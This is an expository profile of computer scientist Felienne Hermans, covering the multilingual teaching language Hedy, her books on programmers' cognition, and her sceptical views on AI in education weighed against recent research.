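During the 2021 lessons, the website was in Dutch, but commands such as `print` and `ask` were in English. One of the 39 children asked why they could not program in Dutch. Hermans thought translating the commands would be a lot of work for little gain because most Dutch people speak English, but the children asked, "Why not?" Many of them spoke another language at home and knew less English than she had assumed.

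The home page now lists 47 languages, while Hermans put the number at 57 in the summer of 2024. The difference may depend on which unfinished translations count, since volunteers can start a language and leave it for others to complete. In French, `number_1 = numbers at random` becomes `nombre_1 = nombres au hasard`. Leiden University's *More than a billion people can now learn to program with Hedy!* (2022) announced versions in Hindi, Bengali and Arabic. The billion in the title refers to people who could use Hedy in their language; far fewer actually used it.

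Keywords are the easy part because there are only about two dozen of them, and children would soon learn them in English anyway. Alaaeddin Swidan, a native Arabic speaker and former doctoral student of Hermans, showed her other obstacles. To print an Arabic sentence with an English command, a child has to switch keyboards in the middle of the line. Arabic also runs from right to left, so the line contains text in two directions.

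Swidan and Hermans (2023), in *A Framework for the Localization of Programming Languages*, list 12 aspects of a language that designers can adapt, and note that even teaching languages with translated keywords often miss some of them. One is numerals. Many people write numbers with digits other than 0 to 9, which most programming languages reject, even though adding two numbers is often a first programming exercise. In a blog post on the paper, Hermans estimates that supporting these digits would not be hard. Punctuation also varies. The Arabic comma and question mark are mirror images of the English ones, and French has its own quotation marks.

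Grammar also makes keywords hard to translate. English needs only the word `times` in `repeat 3 times`, but some languages have different plurals for two, three or more, so Hedy has to accept several keywords for one command. Spanish translators had to choose between the infinitive and the imperative for `print`, which look the same in English. They chose the infinitive, *imprimir*, because other Spanish teaching languages already used it.

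The first attempt at a French version of Hedy, which then had 13 levels, copied the grammar of every level and replaced the English keywords. Hermans rejected it because every later change to a level would have meant editing a separate file for each language. Leiden students instead built a system that stores the keywords separately and inserts them into a shared grammar.

Hermans had expected translation to reduce mental effort, but it also affected how pupils felt about the lessons. In Botswana, teachers valued being able to show children that Setswana, too, is a language of technology. A Turkish-speaking girl in Hermans's own class was glad she could show her schoolwork to her mother, who read hardly any Dutch. The evidence for these benefits is anecdotal, but a count of programming errors would not measure them.

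### Who designs programming languages

Hermans's 2023 inaugural lecture, "The Human Programming Language", was about programming languages that suit learners. She argued that year that much of the syntax that troubles beginners is only convention. If so, it matters who sets the conventions, a question she took up in 2024 with Ari Schlesinger of the University of Georgia.

Hermans and Schlesinger (2024), in *A Case for Feminism in Programming Language Design*, argue that marginalization in the field limits both who takes part and what they study. The podcast Future of Coding illustrates the argument with conferences, where researchers who prove formal properties of a language can expect a hearing, but those who study how people use one can expect rejection, so fewer of them try. Hermans herself was sure that specialists in programming languages would laugh at Hedy, so she sent the paper to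 an education conference, where the reviewers remarked that it was really about language design. She felt unwelcome among the specialists, but she never submitted the paper to them, so we don't know what they would have decided.

Hermans connects the argument to error messages, citing research that girls tend to have less confidence in their ability to program. A child who already doubts herself may take a red "syntax error" as proof that programming is not for her, while a confident one tries again. In the 2021 lessons, girls in particular liked the small steps. Hermans saw similar effects in children without a computer at home and does not regard Hedy as a language for girls. She admits that the structure may limit children who are already full of ideas, but accepts this because they will probably manage without her. She argues that because few women design languages, few designers have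 experienced this kind of discouragement.

Hermans expected the essay's title to annoy people, and it did. In a Hacker News discussion under derdi's post, *A Case for Feminism in Programming Language Design*, one anonymous commenter suspected a hoax and objected that women had helped design many languages, naming the compiler pioneer Grace Hopper. Hopper's work is consistent with Hermans's argument. In the abstract of a talk, *Feminism and programming language design*, Hermans points out that programming began as women's work and asks how men came to create almost all the mainstream languages. Others welcomed the essay, including Gaudet (2024), who wrote in a blog post of the same title that he wished he had read it before attending the conference where Hermans presented it.

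It is harder to show that gender explains the preference for formal work. A language designer could agree that the field neglects its users but blame something else, such as reviewers finding a proof easier to judge than a classroom study. Hedy cannot settle the question, because it shows what one designer did differently after watching beginners, and a male designer could have done the same.

### The foundation

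Hedy began as a hobby project, and Hermans put the code on GitHub only because that made it easy to publish. Strangers began sending corrections within weeks. A small grant from a teaching fellowship at Leiden later paid for the first part-time programmer. Hermans regrets some of the help she accepted early on. One contributor added pop-up badges for completing activities, and she now thinks they distract children from the calm, step-by-step lessons she wanted. She advises anyone who runs an open-source project to hold a weekly meeting. Some of the decisions she used to make alone moved to Hedy's weekly meeting.

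In 2024 the project became a non-profit foundation, Stichting Hedy. SIDN's *Hedy helps schoolchildren everywhere learn to code* reports that the SIDN Fund, linked to the organisation that manages the .nl domain, supported the move and improvements to the code. Hermans is president of the foundation's board, Annelies Vlaar is responsible for finance, and Renée Merbis is secretary. None of them is paid for this work. Hedy is free to use, and the foundation asks for donations to pay for the server, maintenance and improvements. Volunteers do nearly all the translation and don't need programming experience.

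## Two books on how programmers think, and Hermans's views on AI in education

Hermans designed Hedy around research on how much beginners can keep in mind at once. *The Programmer's Brain* (Hermans, 2021) applies similar research to professional developers, who spend almost 60% of their time understanding code, according to a study she cites. In Conf42's *Analyzing the Programmer's Brain*, she recalls giving a talk on some of the material around 2014. The book has also appeared in Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese.

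Hermans does not think programmers have special brains. She told a fellow host of Software Engineering Radio that programmers use the same abilities as someone who looks up the way to a restaurant or reads a difficult article, though perhaps in an unusual combination.

### Three kinds of confusion

In the opening chapter, *Decoding your confusion while coding*, Hermans gives three reasons why someone may not understand a piece of code and connects each to a different kind of memory. Her examples are short programs in three languages that all convert a number into binary, which uses only ones and zeros.

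The program in APL, a language known for its unusual symbols, is one line: `2 2 2 2 2 ⊤ n`. Most programmers have never learned what ⊤ does, so they have no knowledge of it to retrieve from long-term memory, and looking at the code longer will not help.

The Java program calls a ready-made method, `toBinaryString()`. The name makes clear what the method does, but readers who want to know how it works have to look elsewhere in the code while remembering what they have just read. They lack information, and searching for it burdens short-term memory, which holds a few items for no more than about 30 seconds.

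The BASIC program spells out every step. It keeps halving the number and puts each remainder in front of the previous ones. Someone who knows all the commands can still lose track, because the values change each time the loop runs. This overloads working memory, the small mental store in which a person holds and processes information during a task. Hermans recommends writing the values down in a "state table", with a column for each variable and a row for each step. For the number 6, it could look like this:

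| Step | Number | Half, rounded down | Remainder | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 110 |

According to Thirion's detailed reading notes, *The Programmer's Brain* describes working memory as short-term memory applied to a problem. People use short-term memory to remember a phone number and working memory to add numbers up. Because the distinction is slight, the model is more useful for working out why code is confusing than for describing how the brain is organized.

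The Java program also contains a typo, `mian` for `main`. Hermans has described it both as an accident and as something she put in because few people would notice. About ten of the first 2,000 or so buyers e-mailed her about it. She explains that Java programmers have seen `main` so often that they recognise the shape of the line and fill in the word from long-term memory. She may be right, but many readers could have noticed the typo without e-mailing her.

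### What chess masters remember

Experts can fit more information into the same small memory. Hermans explains this with an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who showed chess positions to masters and average players and asked them to rebuild the boards from memory. The masters did much better when the position came from a real game, but the two groups did equally well when the pieces were placed at random. The masters' advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, such as a Sicilian opening, and remembering each group as one item, or "chunk".

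In 1981 Katherine McKeithen of Bell Labs repeated the experiment with programmers. Experts remembered more of a normal program than beginners did, but had hardly any advantage when the lines were scrambled. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found in 1996 that chess masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. But it is well established that experts remember far more than beginners when the material makes sense to them.

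So whether code is readable depends on the reader. On the podcast, Hermans compared code to a Dutch poem, which may be beautiful but is hard to read for anyone who has to look up each word. She therefore recommends "cognitive refactoring". For example, a Java programmer new to Python can make a private copy of the code, rewrite its compact list expressions as ordinary loops, and throw the copy away once the code makes sense. Unlike ordinary refactoring, which improves a program for everyone who maintains it, this helps one person and may make the code worse for colleagues.

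She also recommends flashcards for syntax. A programmer who is about to google a command should make a card for it and go through the cards regularly over a long period.

The publisher promises that such techniques can "radically improve" how people master new technology. Wilson (2021), in *The Programmer's Brain*, called the book the most interesting and useful one about programming he had read in several years. The blog post *Book Review* (2022), written from a free review copy, praises Hermans for checking programmers' feelings against data. Neither reviewer tested the advice. Research on memory gives good reason to expect that regular recall helps programmers remember syntax, but it does not show that developers who use flashcards read unfamiliar code faster or make fewer mistakes. One chapter uses the same model to explain code smells. Hermans had more direct evidence for that explanation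 from her own experiment with Scratch, in which long scripts hindered understanding, although her subjects were schoolchildren.

### Square eyes

*Vierkante ogen*, Hermans's first book in Dutch, is about programmers but not mainly for them. De Geus published it on 27 October 2026. The title comes from a warning to Dutch children about watching too much television. On the book's web page, Hermans (2026) describes its subject as the influence of software on everyone and the way its makers think.

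Her central claim is that people see the world largely through the eyes of programmers. In *AI in week 43*, Hermans (2026) asks what YouTube should show someone who has watched ten cat videos: ten more, a panda for a change, or a speech by Martin Luther King. She says that the people who decide this have power, both the heads of technology companies and the ordinary software builders who make small choices all day. Dutch readers know that the newspapers *De Telegraaf* and NRC have different outlooks, but she argues that software seems to them both neutral and beyond anyone's control. She therefore uses research and stories from her own career to examine what programmers learn at university and how they relate to their employers, education and democracy.

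One habit of thought she describes goes back to Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a human or a computer and has to decide which it is. In Hermans's view, the test made computer scientists believe that only the output matters, not the thinking or feelings behind it.

The YouTube example supports only part of the claim, because it shows that the makers of software influence what people see, but not that users come to think like programmers. It also leaves open how much of the power belongs to programmers, since their employers set the goals. Hermans said in 2023 that Instagram could technically tell people to stop scrolling after 30 minutes, but that this wouldn't be profitable. The book does discuss money. In a passage she quoted in her newsletter on 8 November, Hermans suggests that programmers' old dislike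 of big companies was superficial, and that many mainly resented getting too small a share of the profits.

The book quickly attracted attention. Hermans discussed it on BNR's technology podcast and on Codeklets, a podcast for programmers. NPO Radio 1's *De blik van computerprogrammeurs vormt onze wereld, maar hoe kijken zij eigenlijk?* (2026) presented it on 31 October as an exposé of how the tech world thinks. It is too early to know how well the book's argument will withstand criticism from reviewers, or from programmers who do not recognise themselves in it.

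### From the supermarket to the essay

Hermans's views on AI, like her criticism of the Turing test, start from a concern with what happens to people while they do a task. When Verhoeven interviewed her in 2023 for *Holland Herald*, KLM's in-flight magazine, she was more worried about people losing the ability to think for themselves and to communicate with others than about robots taking over the world. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had been warning that such a takeover might happen, but she did not think it was "necessarily the biggest risk". Her example was the supermarket, where cashiers who used to chat with customers now guard the self-checkouts and deal with people who resent being checked. She supported the European Union's plans for AI regulation, and hoped that people would learn enough about the technology to reject some of it.

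In an undated interview with VU Amsterdam, she linked this worry to the American labour writer Harry Braverman's account of deskilling, the loss of workers' skills when a task is split up or handed to machines. A shoemaker once made a whole shoe, but on the assembly line machines replaced many workers, and those who remained made only a small part of it. Hermans sees the same danger in schoolwork. People who write an essay or prepare a presentation absorb knowledge from many sources, which may later give them new ideas. If we leave the work to a chatbot, she asks, "aren't we deskilling ourselves?"

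The comparison is not exact, because the shoemaker had a skill to lose, while a student who never writes an essay may never acquire the skill. But Hermans's argument is in one way stronger for schools than for factories, since customers needed the factory's shoes and nobody needs another student essay. She made this point herself on 31 March 2026 in *Technology influences us, while we think we think ourselves* (de Jong, 2026), saying that if she wants a good essay she will read *The New Yorker*. She wants to know how her students think, and she wants them to gain confidence by doing something they thought they could not do.

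Students often tell Hermans that they want to learn to work with AI. She answers that the best preparation she can think of is to learn as many facts as possible, so that they can recognise a chatbot's mistakes. This fits *The Programmer's Brain*, in which experts use knowledge in long-term memory to make sense of code. The argument is separate from the one about deskilling. If chatbots made no mistakes, students would not need facts to correct them, but they would still learn nothing from an essay they had not written.

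By 2026 her position on generative AI had hardened, and she told de Jong, "Enough of that misery". She does not use it, and thinks that people in education and healthcare should not want it. She does not expect AI to disappear, but says that people can learn to deal with something by choosing not to use it. She also blames employers who push AI on their staff to raise production.

Hermans is one of 18 co-authors of *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez et al., 2025). The position paper compares the AI industry's influence on universities with that of the tobacco and oil industries. It rejects the claims that universities must embrace AI because it is the future, and that students are all cheating or all need to use it. It calls on universities to counter the industry's marketing and protect critical thinking and academic freedom. Hermans signed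 the paper, but she is listed second to last and may not have written much of it.

### Politicians, exams and the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 the Dutch press was discussing members of parliament who wrote with AI. A common defence was that this is fine as long as they stand by the text. In her newsletter of 25 October, Hermans replied that politicians who write a parliamentary question themselves have to think about the problem. They may become angry or sad, and she hopes they take that feeling into their work. She argues that checking a finished text does not have this effect, even if the text is the same. She adds that language models are biased, and that people who skim a long, complicated text tend to think it is roughly right. An MP could read closely enough to remove the bias, she writes, but probably won't.

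Researchers could test the point about bias by giving MPs biased drafts and counting the corrections they make. The point about feelings is harder to test, and it assumes that MPs used to write their own questions, though their staff may often have written them.

A week later, Hermans wrote that schools had coped rather well with almost four years of ChatGPT. Teachers had understood that graded work done at home no longer proves that a student did it or learned from it. In addition to the change to the final project at her own school, she had seen oral exams, on-site exams and presentations replace long written assignments. These changes took some meetings, but schools already hold meetings about assessment. She also welcomed laptop bans in lecture halls and support in the Dutch parliament for banning chatbots from primary schools. She argued that students should first learn to work independently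 and form their own thoughts. Her account describes what one teacher saw around her, and other schools may have found the change harder.

Hermans was delighted that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had reached what she called a very similar conclusion. In its eight principles for AI in education, MIT warns that overreliance on chatbots can weaken memory and critical thinking, and asks teachers to define a lesson's purpose before considering AI. But MIT would then have teachers use AI "if it's helpful but not if it isn't", which leaves more room for it than Hermans does when she says education should not want AI.

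### Does AI deskill students?

The best available test of her argument is a Stanford University research review, which Schwartz (2026) covered in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, published in the American newspaper *Education Week* on 10 November. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers on AI in education in their collection met their standard for evidence of cause and effect. Most of the 52 were randomised trials. They conclude that AI is more likely to help students when it explains material or guides practice than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently.

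Some of the studies closely resemble Hermans's examples. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In Canada, beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the solution. American college students who mainly used AI to draft essays handed in better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote an essay without AI.

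The essay result supports Hermans less than it may seem to. The students lost an advantage, which means AI had not taught them to write better. For deskilling in Braverman's sense, they would have to have become worse than before. The comparison was also exploratory and did not show that the way students used AI caused the difference. The Brazilian result is stronger, because AI users did worse than other students, but it still concerns what people failed to learn from one task. None of this research follows students long enough to show whether they lose abilities over several years, as Hermans fears.

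Other results in the review favour AI. In two studies, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI. American high school students with an interactive AI tool did better than classmates with a digital textbook, immediately and several days later. In one study, students learned most if they were good at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers. Hermans would probably say that checking answers requires knowing facts, but the finding also supports the students who ask her to teach them how to work with AI.

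### The case for AI in the classroom

The case for AI in education is strongest when a teacher directs it. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes Goblins, a maths program introduced to 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils step by step, in writing or aloud, through a cartoon version of their own teacher. The tutor could speak Spanish and six other languages. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week went on to score 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who solved fewer or none. The organisation behind the study equated this difference with about three extra months of learning, but the pupils who solved more problems may have been keener on maths to begin with.

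The same researcher, Jing Liu, also ran a randomised trial at the University of Maryland. Fifteen of 30 professors added an AI assistant to their courses, and their students became less engaged and got lower grades. Liu wanted both studies to come out together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. Sawchuk (2026) reports in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* that a new review found deep flaws in the large research summaries that rate AI highly.

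AI can also help teachers with feedback. Walker and colleagues found that teachers who received AI drafts gave more and better feedback without spending more time on it. Students who got feedback directly from AI performed at least as well as those who got it from a teacher, and in some studies they found it clearer and more motivating. These findings complicate Hermans's warning against handing teachers' work to AI. She told VU Amsterdam that a grading program may reject a whole answer over a misplaced full stop, while a teacher can follow the student's reasoning and award half marks. That fairly describes the grading programs she knew as a student, but a language model can also comment on reasoning.

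Her other objection is about relationships. She says that students write for a teacher who will read their work, and that they sometimes ask a question in class only because nobody else does and they feel sorry for the teacher, but still learn from asking. One trial gives her some support. Giving teachers a general AI assistant lowered their students' motivation and confidence, and the students of weaker teachers also learned less. Matthew Kraft, a researcher who sees a use for AI tutoring, shares part of her concern. He told Education Week (2026) that AI cannot guarantee good attendance or strong relationships, both of which successful tutoring needs.

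Better test scores alone would probably not change Hermans's mind. In her newsletter of 1 November she asked for whom AI works, if it works at all, and at what price. She had already raised one drawback in 2023, the energy that data centres use. On the question of whom AI works for, Goblins seemed to reach some pupils who are often hard to engage, including those still learning English and those with disabilities. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students.
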